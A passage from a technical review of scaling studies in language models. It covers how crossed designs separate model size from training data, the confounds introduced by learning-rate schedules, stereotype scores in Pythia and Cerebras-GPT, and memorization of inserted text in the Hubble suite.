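| Design | Slope against log N | Slope against log C |
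|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens | b | b |
| Constant ratio | b + c | (b + c) / 2 |
| Fixed compute | b − c | none, because compute doesn't vary |

We can also write the model with tokens per parameter in place of tokens, as in the discussion of Pythia:

S = a + (b + c) × log N + c × log(D/N).

This equation describes the same scores, but the coefficient of log N is now b + c instead of b. "The effect of size" therefore has no definite value until we specify what stays constant. Pythia can estimate the effect of size at a constant number of tokens, but not at a constant number of tokens per parameter, because that requires c.

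### An invented example in which the trend reverses

The numbers below are made up to illustrate the algebra. Suppose b is +3 and c is −4, so larger models score higher and longer training lowers the score.

| | 20 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50 | 46 |
| 10 billion parameters | 53 | 49 |

A team with a fixed-token suite compares two models in the same column and finds a rise of 3 points. A team that keeps a constant ratio of 20 tokens per parameter compares the top left model with the bottom right one and finds a fall of 1 point. A team with a fixed compute budget compares the top right model with the bottom left one, both trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, and finds a rise of 7 points. All three measurements are correct, and the fixed-token and constant-ratio trends have opposite signs whenever b and c have opposite signs and c is larger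 in magnitude.

Published results on quantization show the same reversal. Quantization means storing a model's parameters at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but usually raises its loss. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) measured the extra loss at 20 checkpoints for each of six Pythia sizes, from 160M to 12B. At any given precision, the fitted formula is

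extra loss ∝ D^0.525 / N^0.226,

where N leaves out embeddings. Taking logarithms turns this into the simple model above, with b = −0.226 and c = 0.525. By this formula, a model with ten times the parameters suffers 41% less extra loss if both models train on the same number of tokens, but about twice as much if both train on the same number of tokens per parameter. The exponent for data comes from unfinished training runs, however, and later experiments cast doubt on it.

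### What the simple model leaves out

The effect of size may depend on the amount of training text. Adding a term d × log N × log D to the model allows for this. The slope in a fixed-token suite is then b + d × log D, so a trend measured at 300 billion tokens may not hold at 30 billion or 3 trillion. Size and training text seem to interact this way in Pythia, where the link between accuracy and word frequency strengthened far more during training in the 12B model than in the 1B model.

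Du and colleagues found that on several tests, models stay near chance until their loss falls below a threshold. On tests like these, the slope is close to zero for small models, steep around the threshold and shallow again near a perfect score. Two suites with the same design could therefore give different slopes because they cover different model sizes.

The letter c also covers more than one kind of change. More training tokens can mean new documents or another pass through the same ones, and the two are very different for a behaviour such as reciting training text. Cerebras-GPT's larger models train on more distinct documents, while the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated corpus spend the last third of their training on a second pass.

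Subtracting Pythia's slope, b, from Cerebras-GPT's slope, b + c, doesn't reliably give c, even though both suites use the Pile. The subtraction would work if the difference in recipes raised the score of every model in one suite by the same amount, because a constant difference doesn't change a slope. But the recipes differ in ways that depend on size. Pythia's two smallest models get worse late in training, and the initial rise in learning rate takes up a much larger share of training in Cerebras-GPT's smallest model than in its largest. Any effect of such differences would end up in the estimate of c. Subtraction also increases random error. If each slope has a standard error of 1 point, their difference has a standard error of 1.4 points.

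### Why a checkpoint isn't a finished short run

Pythia's checkpoints look like a free supply of shorter training runs. Researchers could compare the 12B model at 30, 100 and 300 billion tokens, do the same for the other sizes, and estimate b and c from one suite. The difficulty is the learning rate. On a cosine schedule, its value at token t, after the initial rise, is

minimum + ½ × (peak − minimum) × (1 + cos(πt / T)),

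where T is the planned length of the run. Because T is part of the formula from the beginning, extending a run changes the schedule that would have been best all along, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out. With T at 300 billion tokens and a minimum of a tenth of the peak, the learning rate after 20 billion tokens is still 99% of the peak. In a run planned for 20 billion tokens, it would by then have fallen to 10%.

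Hoffmann and colleagues tested schedules up to five times longer than the actual run and found that loss was clearly worse once the schedule exceeded the run by more than about 25%. By that standard, only checkpoints from the last fifth of a run are fair substitutes for finished models. In a 300-billion-token run, that range starts at 240 billion tokens, which is far too narrow for measuring the effect of data.

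How much this matters depends on what researchers want to estimate. Hoffmann's team suspected that mismatched learning-rate schedules explained why Kaplan and colleagues had recommended such large models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using more than 900 training runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They started from a setup like Kaplan's, corrected one thing at a time, and after each correction estimated the exponent that links the best model size to compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

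| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Similar to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the initial rise in learning rate for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching a cosine schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with other settings tuned for each size | 0.50 |

Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run barely changed the exponent, and the team reached Hoffmann's value without lowering the learning rate. Lowering it did reduce the loss substantially, and the benefit grew with compute. So unfinished runs can give the right balance between parameters and data even when their losses are too high.

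*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends using checkpoints to predict loss and reports that formulas fitted to whole training curves predict losses well. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of such formulas, found that including checkpoints only sometimes made the fits more stable, and that the benefit depended on other choices in the analysis.

### A data effect that came from the learning rate

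Checkpoints can be misleading about behaviours other than loss. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) re-examined the claim that more training data makes models harder to quantize. They followed SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from quantization rose early, stayed fairly level for trillions of tokens, and then jumped when the learning rate began to fall.

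They then trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens, and at several points made a finished copy by lowering the learning rate. Quantization damaged these copies to a similar degree, although their training lengths differed by up to a factor of ten. When they used cosine schedules, they reproduced the earlier finding that damage grows with the number of training tokens. Without the cosine schedule, damage grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and did not grow at 160 million.

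Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies had mostly measured an effect of the learning rate. If so, the exponent of 0.525 for data is too high, and the reversal described above may not be real. Damage rises with size in a constant-ratio suite only if the exponent for data is larger than 0.226. The evidence against 0.525 is good, but the controlled comparisons of token budgets only included models of up to 160 million parameters.

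The learning rate could also explain why a bias score rises from one Pythia checkpoint to the next. It does affect ordinary test scores, and it accounted for most of OLMo 2 7B's gain on multiple-choice tests during midtraining.

### Schedules with a separate cooldown

For each model size, a team can use one long run to produce finished models at many token budgets, which takes less compute than training each one from scratch. The learning rate rises as usual, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only in a short final phase called the cooldown. To make a finished 100-billion-token model, the team can take the checkpoint at 80 billion tokens and lower the learning rate over the next 20 billion. It can then go back to the 80-billion-token checkpoint, continue at the constant rate, and branch off again later.

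*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared this method with cosine schedules. For a model with 210 million parameters, a cooldown over the last 20% of training gave almost exactly the same loss as a well-tuned cosine schedule of the same length. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 46.20 on a group of standard tests when trained with a cooldown and 46.26 when trained with a cosine schedule. For models of 33 to 360 million parameters trained at 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter, branching from one run per size took about half the compute of separate cosine runs. The researchers estimate that Hoffmann's experiments would have needed 2.4 × 10²³ operations this way instead of 5.6 × 10²³.

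*Survey of Optimizers* notes that the best peak learning rate may depend on the token budget, so the constant part of the run may not be entirely independent of the planned length. A rate that suits a 500-billion-token run could be slightly wrong for the 50-billion-token branch, and a small part of any measured data effect would then come from the learning rate rather than the amount of data.

For suites that already exist, averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints is a possible substitute for training shorter runs. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports that averages taken partway through a cosine run had about the same loss as finished shorter runs. With a constant learning rate, averaging closed only part of the gap in loss. Averaging is therefore a reasonable way to estimate a shorter run's loss, but it is risky for estimating other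 properties, which may differ between averaged and finished models. In Catalan-Tatjer's experiments, averages had higher loss than cooled-down models at full precision, yet matched or beat them after 3-bit quantization.

### Crossing sizes with amounts of text

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) uses one of the broadest crossed designs, with 104 models trained from scratch. Its core grid combines four model sizes, from 11 to 411 million parameters, with eight ratios, from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. The team trained this grid on each of three web-based corpora, leaving out runs that needed more text than the corpus held, and added a few models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters.

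They found a simple pattern in the loss. Subtracting the part of the loss that remains at any scale and plotting the rest against compute on logarithmic axes gave a straight line for each ratio, and the lines were nearly parallel. More overtraining shifts the line but hardly changes its slope. If M is the number of tokens per parameter, this corresponds to

loss = E + (p × M^η + q × M^(−η)) × C^(−η),

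which is the usual loss formula rewritten for the case where its exponents for parameters and data are equal. Here p measures the loss from having too few parameters, and q the loss from having too little data.

Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to five models. Four of them were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With those four alone, the bracket would have been a constant, and fitting could not have separated p from q. The fifth model, with 11 million parameters and 320 tokens per parameter, made the separation possible and used about 1% of the five models' total compute. The resulting formula predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, although that run took about 300 times as much compute as all five together.

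One extra run was enough because the team already had a good formula for loss. Few safety behaviours have such a formula, and the study predicted individual tests less accurately than their average. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama corpus, the predicted average error over 17 tests was within 0.05% of the true value, but predictions for four individual tests missed by 5% to 26%. On another corpus, one missed by 82%. A stereotype or truthfulness test is a single test, so researchers should expect prediction errors closer to those for the four individual tests than to that for the average. Models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter also deviated from the trend, which limits how short the runs in a grid can usefully be.

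Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, modelled test accuracy directly. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, at five ratios of tokens to parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Accuracy often followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, rising faster and faster at first and then levelling off. A straight line would have missed both bends. For accuracy Q, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, they propose

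−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β.

The formula has separate terms for size and data and no term that combines them. But with natural logarithms it is the same as

Q = exp(−A / N^α) × exp(−B / D^β),

so accuracy is one number that depends on size multiplied by another that depends on data. Suppose a larger model raises the size factor from 0.6 to 0.8. That adds 10 points of accuracy if the data factor is 0.5, and 18 points if it is 0.9. Size and data can thus interact when we measure in percentage points and not when we measure in logarithms, so a claim that they interact should name the scale. Krajewski and colleagues checked the formula on their largest runs and on all those with 160 tokens per parameter, none of which they had used for fitting. Its predictions were off by 1.8 points on average.

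### Gemstones and the choice of checkpoints

In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) released 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, all trained on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. The suite is particularly useful for other researchers because its checkpoints are public. They were saved every 2 billion tokens, and there are more than 4,000 in total. Checkpoints from the same model at 50 and 300 billion tokens had the same learning rate, so a difference between them can't come from a falling learning rate, as it could in Pythia. The team also made cooled-down versions at ten points in the first 100 billion tokens, and trained every model again for 100 billion tokens at half the learning rate.

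Gemstones also varies the shape of its models at nearly the same parameter count. One of its 1-billion-parameter models has 36 narrow layers, another has 18 wider ones and a third has 8 very wide ones. The deeper models had higher average accuracy on standard tests for about the same compute. Depth is therefore a plausible cause of any irregular change in results between Pythia's 410M model and its 1B model, which has fewer layers.

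The suite also shows how much a conclusion about size and data can depend on the analysis. McLeish and colleagues repeatedly estimated the exponent that links the best model size to compute, using different checkpoints and two methods from Hoffmann's paper. The table gives the results with embedding parameters counted.

| Checkpoints used | Tracing the lowest loss at each level of compute | Fitting the loss formula |
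|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Above 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |

An exponent of 0.46 means that with ten times the compute, the optimal model is about 2.9 times as large, while 0.80 means it is 6.3 times as large. The high value is probably due to the limited range of the remaining checkpoints. After 120 billion tokens, even the 2-billion-parameter models have had 60 tokens per parameter, so none of those checkpoints is close to the usual optimum of about 20. Fitting the formula was less sensitive to the choice of checkpoints. But the two methods disagree considerably even with all the data, so a crossed design doesn't by itself guarantee a precise answer.

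None of these three studies measured bias, toxicity or memorization, but they show that separating size from data is practical. The Gemstones checkpoints would let researchers try the same separation on safety tests without training new models, though only up to 2 billion parameters.

### What a crossed design costs

Crossing sizes with token budgets sounds expensive, but most of the cost is in the longest runs of the largest models. Suppose a team trains models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. By the 6 × N × D formula, this takes

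6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.7 × 10²² operations.

Training both sizes again on 100 billion tokens adds 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 20%. Hubble, a suite built for studying memorization, uses this grid of sizes and token budgets. If the longer runs have a constant learning rate, the team needs to train only the cooldowns. A cooldown of 20 billion tokens for each size, starting from its checkpoint at 80 billion, would add 4%.

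Similarly, training a second set of Pythia models on 30 billion tokens each would add 10% to the compute used for the first set. Thirty billion tokens would be too few for the largest model, which would have only 2.5 tokens per parameter, well below the range in which Gadre's models followed a regular trend. In the grid of 1 and 8 billion parameters, the lowest ratio is 12.5 tokens per parameter.

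Four models are enough to estimate the effect of size at each token budget, the effect of data at each size, and whether the two interact. Detecting a curve or a threshold takes at least three levels of size or data. Estimates from only four models are also sensitive to random variation. If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, as they do for some DataDecide models, the average effect of size in the grid also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The interaction is one difference minus another, so its standard deviation is 4 points. If the larger model scored 3 points higher after 100 billion tokens and 8 points higher after 500 billion, the apparent interaction of 5 points could easily be noise.

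Repeating runs with new seeds reduces this uncertainty, but larger models take much more compute to repeat. Repeating both 1-billion-parameter runs would add 11% to the compute for the four-model grid, while repeating both 8-billion-parameter runs would add 89%.

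## Do stereotype scores rise with size under both designs?

Larger models score higher on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyped preferences, in both Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. Pythia's score rises from 56.6 at 70M parameters to 64.0 at 12B, and Cerebras-GPT's rises from 52.9 at 111M to 65.7 at 13B. Which suite looks more biased depends on whether we compare models of equal size or equal training compute.

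### How CrowS-Pairs works

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences written by crowdworkers in the United States. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but one is about a historically disadvantaged group and the other about an advantaged one. In one pair, for example, nobody would expect an important discovery from the astrophysicist, who is a woman in one sentence and a man in the other. The pairs cover nine categories, from race (516 pairs) to disability (60).

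The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. Each pair counts equally, however small the difference in probability.

Nangia and colleagues designed the test for masked models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Their method hides each word that the two sentences share and measures how probable it is given the rest. It doesn't score the words that differ, so it doesn't matter that "John" is a more common name than "Shaniqua". Pythia and Cerebras-GPT models predict text only from left to right, and Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to apply their method to such models. Biderman and colleagues instead compared the perplexities of the two whole sentences, which lets word frequency affect the score.

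Many of the pairs are also flawed. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, checked a random sample of 100 pairs and found only 3% free of problems. One pair contrasts a Scottish racehorse with an American one. In another, one sentence says a man has very little money because he is poor, and the other says it is because he is rich, which makes no sense.

In *French CrowS-Pairs*, Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022) repaired at most 150 of the English pairs. They also dropped 41 and added 210 based on stereotypes submitted by French volunteers, for a total of 1,677 pairs. Biderman and colleagues used this version and believe it dealt with the criticisms, but the repairs cover only about a tenth of the original pairs, so most of the problems that Blodgett and colleagues found probably remain.

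### The scores

Dey and colleagues tested both suites. The table gives the overall score and two of the nine categories.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | All pairs | Gender | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 4,260 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 66.2 |
| Pythia 160M | 1,850 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 66.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 740 | 60.1 | 61.9 | 72.3 |
| Pythia 1B | 296 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 73.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 212 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 72.3 |
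| Pythia 2.8B | 108 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 78.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 44 | 65.6 | 66.6 | 72.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 25 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 72.3 |
| Cerebras-GPT 111M | 20 | 52.9 | 55.6 | 60.0 |
| Cerebras-GPT 256M | 20 | 56.9 | 57.8 | 67.7 |
| Cerebras-GPT 590M | 20 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | 20 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 69.2 |
| Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | 20 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 67.7 |
| Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 20 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 72.3 |
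| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 20 | 65.7 | 67.5 | 73.8 |

Dey and colleagues cite the original test, but these scores probably come from the revised one. A score of 66.2 is impossible with the original's 60 disability pairs, because 39 pairs give 65.0 and 40 give 66.7. All the disability scores in the table fit 65 pairs, as do the scores Névéol and colleagues report for their English version.

Dey and colleagues also say that Cerebras-GPT models are less biased on average than GPT-3, OPT 175B and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, whose disability scores fit the original 60 pairs, so this comparison probably mixes two versions of the test. The effect may be small, since Névéol and colleagues found little difference between the versions for English masked language models.

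### How big a gap has to be

A different set of equally good sentence pairs would give a somewhat different score. For a model that prefers the stereotyped sentence in a share p of n pairs, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

With p at 0.6, this is 1.3 points for 1,500 pairs and 1.2 points for 1,677.

The standard error of the gap between two models is roughly √(d / n), where d is the share of pairs on which they choose differently and n is the number of pairs. If their choices were unrelated, d would be about 48% and the standard error 1.7 points. If they agreed as much as small Pythia models with different seeds do on ordinary tests (a kappa of about 0.5), d would be 24% and the standard error 1.2 points. Dey and colleagues don't report choices on individual pairs, so d can't be calculated. As a rough guide, gaps below 2.4 points could easily be noise, and gaps above 3.4 points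 probably aren't. These thresholds don't allow for differences between training runs, and each model in the table comes from a single run.

### Does bias grow with size in both suites?

Dey and colleagues first interpret the results as showing that bias tends to grow with model size in both suites, and the overall scores support this. From the smallest model to the largest, the score rises by 7.4 points in Pythia and 12.8 in Cerebras-GPT, well beyond the sampling error. Pythia's score falls twice along the way, by 0.8 and 1.6 points, but both falls are small enough to be noise. Without the two smallest Pythia models, which get worse at predicting text late in training, the score still rises by 3.9 points.

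Pythia's 12B model has higher stereotype scores than its 70M model in all nine categories. In Cerebras-GPT, the largest model scores higher than the smallest in eight of the nine, and both score 78.5 on the ninth, sexual orientation.

But a higher score doesn't always mean a stronger preference. On race, Cerebras-GPT's 111M model scored 41.3, meaning it preferred the less stereotyped sentence in most pairs. The 13B model scored 55.1, which is closer to the neutral score of 50. Word frequency may explain this. Language models learn the frequencies of single words first, and words for advantaged groups may be more common in the training text. A small model that relied heavily on frequency would then often choose the less stereotyped sentence, and part of the rise with size would come from better language modelling rather than learning more stereotypes.

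In a straight-line fit to each suite, the stereotype score rises by 4.2 points for every tenfold increase in parameters in Pythia and by 5.8 points in Cerebras-GPT. If the suites differed only in their token budgets, the difference of 1.6 points would be the effect of ten times as much text. This difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points and depends heavily on which models we include. From about 1.3 billion parameters upwards, the score rises by 8.1 points in Cerebras-GPT and only 2.2 in Pythia.

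### Does a fixed amount of text give similar bias at every size?

The second reading is that models trained on a fixed amount of data may pick up similar levels of bias whatever their size. Dey and colleagues give Pythia's disability scores as an example. But each score is based on only 65 pairs, so one changed choice moves it by 1.5 points, and the standard error for a single model is nearly 6 points. The scores range from 66.2 to 78.5, which is consistent with either no trend or a substantial one.

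Pythia's overall score is much more informative, and it rises by 7.4 points, which contradicts the strong form of this reading. A weaker form is plausible, in which bias rises less steeply with size when every model trains on the same amount of text.

### Equal size, equal compute and equal loss

The next table shows how many points higher or lower each of the four largest Cerebras-GPT models scored than a Pythia model of about the same size, compute or loss. The Pythia model is in brackets.

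| Cerebras-GPT model | Similar size | Similar compute | Similar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | −4.2 (1.4B) | +1.8 (160M) | −2.5 (410M) |
| 2.7B | −1.8 (2.8B) | +1.0 (410M) | 0.0 (1B) |
| 6.7B | −1.7 (6.9B) | +1.0 (2.8B) | +1.0 (2.8B) |
| 13B | +1.7 (12B) | +1.7 (12B) | +1.7 (12B) |

Cerebras-GPT's 1.3B model scored 57.6 and Pythia's 1.4B model scored 61.8. The Pythia model trained on about 11 times as much text, at 212 tokens per parameter instead of 20. This gap of 4.2 points is the only one in the table that is clearly larger than sampling error. At the next two sizes, Pythia trained on about 6 times and then about twice as much text as Cerebras-GPT, and the gap in scores shrinks too. We would expect this pattern if more training text raises the score of a model of a given size.

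Third, Dey and colleagues report that Cerebras-GPT models score roughly 1 to 2 points higher than Pythia models trained with similar compute. They suggest that compute-optimal training extracts bias from the data more efficiently, possibly because the models are larger. They calculate the gaps correctly, but each is small enough to be noise. All four gaps have the same sign, which is mildly suggestive, but every model answered the same pairs, so a quirk of the test could push all the gaps in one direction.

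The matches are also selective. Pythia's 160M model used nearly 50% more compute than the Cerebras-GPT 1.3B model it is paired with. Pythia's 6.9B model, the highest-scoring in its suite, has no match. Interpolating between Cerebras-GPT's 6.7B and 13B models gives a score of about 65.0 at the same compute, slightly below the Pythia model's 65.6.

The 13B and 12B models are the most useful check on this reading because they have nearly the same compute, loss and tokens per parameter. The 13B Cerebras-GPT model still scored 1.7 points higher, a gap as large as in most of the other compute-matched pairs. Compute-optimal training can't explain this gap, since both models are close to compute-optimal.

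Chance could explain this gap, and so could the remaining differences between the recipes:

- Pythia's tokenizer was built for the Pile, while Cerebras-GPT uses GPT-2's. Perplexity averages over tokens, so splitting a name into more pieces can change which sentence has the lower perplexity.
- Pythia encodes word positions by rotating the numbers that represent each token, and Cerebras-GPT learns a separate set of numbers for each position.
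- Each Pythia layer runs its attention and feed-forward parts side by side. Cerebras-GPT runs them one after the other.

If these differences added 1.7 points at every size, they would account for nearly all of the compute-matched gaps. The size-matched gap at 1.3 billion parameters would then understate the effect of training text, which would be closer to 6 points than 4. Nobody has measured whether the offset is the same at smaller sizes, and given sampling error, the offset could be anywhere from zero to about 4 points.

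Among models with similar loss, the differences in stereotype score go in both directions and average close to zero. Stereotype scores may therefore follow loss more closely than size, as average accuracy does in OPT. But four noisy comparisons can't rule out a separate effect of size.

### Pythia's results on WinoBias

Biderman and colleagues measured bias in four sizes of Pythia, from 70M to 6.9B, as part of their experiment with swapped pronouns. The larger models were more biased on the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs. They suggest that larger models are better at capturing correlations in their training text and so learn biased ones more strongly.

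Biderman and colleagues also used WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations. In their version, a model might read about a mover and a librarian and then choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". Choosing the stereotyped pronoun half the time means no bias. On this test, they suggest the opposite trend, that larger models show less stereotypical bias because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns.

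Both explanations appeal to the greater capacity of larger models, one to explain more bias and the other to explain less. Neither is very convincing until someone tests it separately. The researchers leave open whether the fluctuations in CrowS-Pairs scores during training reflect real changes or an unreliable test. WinoBias has fewer flaws than CrowS-Pairs, but still many. Blodgett and colleagues found that 38% of sampled items in one half of WinoBias and 22% in the other were free of problems.

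Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, used WinoBias differently and found more bias in the larger of two Pythia models. They asked the models for the gender of each person in a sentence, with "male", "female" and "not specified" as the possible answers. When the sentence didn't reveal the person's gender, the 6.9B model gave more probability to the two gendered answers than the 160M model did, especially to "male". But the 160M model is a poor baseline. When "female" was the right answer, its accuracy stayed close to zero throughout training, so it may have been unable to do the task.

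Patel and colleagues also followed the 6.9B model through training, so size stayed constant while the amount of text grew. Until about step 80,000, or 24 tokens per parameter, the model handled "male" and "female" answers about equally well. After that it became better at "male" answers and more confident in them. Their measure of the gap grew from 0.05 at that step to 0.73 at the end of training, while accuracy on LAMBADA improved by only 1.7%.

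This fits the idea that longer training increases bias, but the learning rate was also falling over the same period. A simpler measure, the share of stereotyped answers, did not visibly change around step 80,000.

### Other recent evidence

Some studies of other models suggest that the direction of the trend depends on how researchers measure bias. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama models for both implicit and explicit bias. To measure implicit bias, they had a model choose names to go with words such as "good" and "bad". To measure explicit bias, they had it rate how far it agreed with a stereotyped statement. Implicit bias rose and explicit bias fell as parameters and training data increased. A single bias score could therefore rise or fall with size, depending on which kind of bias it mostly measures.

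*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) similarly found, across models from several families, that the relationship between bias and size depends on the test. Bias was significantly correlated with parameter count in 9 of 15 combinations of dataset and category when prompts compared social groups side by side, but in only 1 of 15 when prompts covered one group at a time. Neither study isolates size as well as Pythia does, because their models also differ in training data and other respects.

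The Pythia and Cerebras-GPT scores all come from models without post-training, which can change bias considerably at a fixed model size. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias in Olmo 3's 7B model at several stages of training. By its measure, the proportion of bias was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after training on example answers and 51.5% after the final reinforcement learning stage.

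## Does memorization of sensitive text depend on size, on data, or on both?

Memorization depends on both model size and the amount of training data. In Hubble, the suite that trains models of two sizes on two amounts of text, the larger models memorized inserted passages after fewer copies. Models trained on more text were less likely to memorize a passage that appeared the same number of times. Because these effects oppose each other, a suite whose larger models also train on more text can hide both.

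A model has memorized a text if training on it left the model with information specific to that text. In a strict test, researchers give the model the beginning of a passage and check whether it continues it word for word. A more sensitive test is whether the model gives the passage a higher probability than a similar model that never trained on it. Membership inference uses signals like this to tell whether a text was in the training data.

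### Number of copies and share of the corpus

Suppose a passage appears 16 times in the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows what could happen to that passage in a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Suite | Copies (1B, then 8B) | Copies per billion tokens (1B, then 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter, same number of copies | 16, 16 | 0.8, 0.1 |
| 20 tokens per parameter, same share of the corpus | 16, 128 | 0.8, 0.8 |
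| 300 billion tokens at every size | 16, 16 | 0.05, 0.05 |

The first row applies to a document that exists in only 16 places, no matter how much text the developers collect. The second row applies to a suite like Cerebras-GPT, whose larger models train on larger samples of the same corpus.

In a fixed-token suite that shares one corpus, such as Pythia, every model trains on the same number of copies of a given passage, and those copies make up the same share of its training data. If Pythia's larger models memorize more, the difference can't be due to more copies or a larger share.

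We can add copies to the earlier formula for a behaviour score. Let M measure memorization, for example as the percentage of biographies that a model completes correctly, and let n be the number of copies. Then

M = a + b × log N + k × log n − s × log D.

Here k is the gain from ten times as many copies, and s is the loss from ten times as much training text with the same number of copies. The loss s is zero if only the number of copies matters, and equals k if only the share n/D matters.

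The slope against model size is b in a fixed-token suite. In a constant-ratio suite, it is b − s if the number of copies stays the same, and b − s + k if the copies' share of the training data stays the same. Two teams could use the same model sizes and the same ratio of tokens to parameters but find different trends because one fixed the number of copies and the other fixed their share.

### Hubble's grid

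In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight core models, one for each combination of 1 or 8 billion parameters, 100 or 500 billion tokens, and standard or perturbed data. The smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one. The perturbed data are the standard data with passages inserted between documents. These passages include excerpts from books and news-like Wikipedia articles, synthetic biographies, court cases, chat logs and questions from standard tests.

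The team randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some smaller collections used fewer levels. Random assignment matters because some sentences are easy to predict without memorization. If these also tended to have more copies, it would be hard to tell whether predictability or repetition made a model complete them. The team also removed 7,540 training documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, so that a text assigned zero copies was absent from the training data.

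The insertions total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger, too little to change the models' general abilities noticeably. The 1B models were trained on 100 and 500 tokens per parameter, and the 8B models on 12.5 and 62.5.

For the same number of copies of a sensitive text, memorization decreased with more training data and increased with model size. On nearly all tests, the 8B model's memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Among the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8B model memorized more than the 1B model at the same number of copies, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies.

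Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. The comparison at equal counts supports the slightly weaker claim that s is greater than zero. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies among 100 billion tokens would have the same effect as 80 copies among 500 billion. The closest count to 80 in Hubble's larger corpus is 64, which is near enough for a rough check on the public models.

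The number of copies needed to detect memorization also depends on the test. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, 4 copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability the model gave it, but word-for-word continuation improved only at 16 copies. After 16 copies of a biography, the model could supply a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the biography, but it did much worse if the prompt contained only the person's name. A single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the inserted test sets.

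The team also trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high counts, the 8B model trained on paraphrases was better at recalling details from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies. Removing exact duplicates from a corpus would therefore leave some of the privacy risk.

Each combination of size, corpus and data condition has only one run, so chance could affect the comparison between 1B and 8B. It matters less for comparisons between insertion counts, which use many texts within the same model. To check whether different kinds of inserted text interfered with one another, the team trained three 1B models, each with insertions for only one of copyright, privacy or test contamination. These models closely matched the one that had all three kinds.

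### When the copies appear

The position of the copies in training can affect memorization even if their number and share stay the same. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, restricting the insertions to one half or one quarter of the run. A model given the insertions only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, but one given them only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model given them throughout. Biderman and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a sequence's position in training did not affect its memorization in Pythia.

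Forgetting may also explain part of the effect of corpus size, because with the same number of copies of a passage, a larger corpus leaves more training after the last one. If n copies fall at random points in a run of D tokens, the model trains on an average of D / (n + 1) tokens after the last copy. For 16 copies, that is about 6 billion tokens in Hubble's smaller corpus and 29 billion in its larger one.

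Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training, but a newer experiment suggests that the benefit depends on the learning rate. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B with the original data order, but replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with chosen documents. They could then compare their model with the Allen Institute's own, which had trained on the same text apart from the replaced chunks.

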